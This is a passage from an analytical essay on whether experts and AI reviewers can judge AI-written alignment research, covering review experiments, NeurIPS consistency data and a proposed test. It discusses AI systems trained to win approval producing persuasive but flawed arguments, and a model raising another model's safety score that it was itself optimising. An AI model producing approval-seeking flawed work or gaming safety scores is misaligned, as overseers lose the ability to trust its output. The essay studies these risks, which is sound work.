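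The rejections show only that experts can recognise plainly bad work, which few people doubted. A reviewer who rejected every paper would have had the same record. To test whether reviewers can tell good research from bad, Kirgis and colleagues would have needed some good papers from the agents and some bad ones that looked good.

The reviewers were also unusually well prepared, because they had spent months on the same questions. Their preparation helps to show whether an agent can do research, but people would most want to delegate questions they have no time for, and nobody will have spent months on those.

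The AI reviewers' record is just as hard to interpret. The agents had another copy of the model review their papers. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts. Kirgis and colleagues note that it may have been recognising poor quality, or it may have been rejecting everything. An outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

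Ordinary peer review gives some idea of how well people judge research of this kind. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. This is evidence against relying on quick human review. It is weaker evidence that experts would miss serious errors, since conference reviewers have only a few hours and disagree about which correct papers are interesting.

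### What would change people's minds

Neither experiment tested conceptual research, where the two sides disagree most. A better test would mix sound alignment arguments with ones whose serious flaws took experts months to find. Reviewers who had not seen the arguments before would evaluate them with the help of AI critics and plenty of time. Some of the flawed arguments should come from an AI system trained to win approval, since honest people's mistakes may be easier to spot.

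If the reviewers approved many of the flawed arguments, Leike and Christiano should become less confident. If the reviewers rejected nearly all of the flawed arguments and accepted most of the sound ones, Yudkowsky would have to give up the claim that people cannot tell them apart. He could still make that claim about arguments whose flaws nobody ever finds, because the test cannot include them.

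Wentworth could reasonably remain unconvinced for longer. Even if reviewers rejected all of 50 flawed arguments, they might still miss up to about 6% of such arguments, because reviewers with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance ($0.94^{50}$) of rejecting all 50. That would be an excellent result for ordinary research, but not for a decision where even one error would be unacceptable. He would need to see a reliable check for each property that survival depends on, including checks that work when someone has tried hard to defeat them.

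In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike, who now works at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards with each new model. Yudkowsky fears they will not have enough time. Leike's argument would be stronger if methods that raised a model's test scores also made it behave better after release, and still worked on its successors. Chen and colleagues made a start by having Claude Sonnet 5 choose training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the early version's safety score to 65%, while the released version scored 72%. But Sonnet's task was to raise that same score, and nobody has tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.
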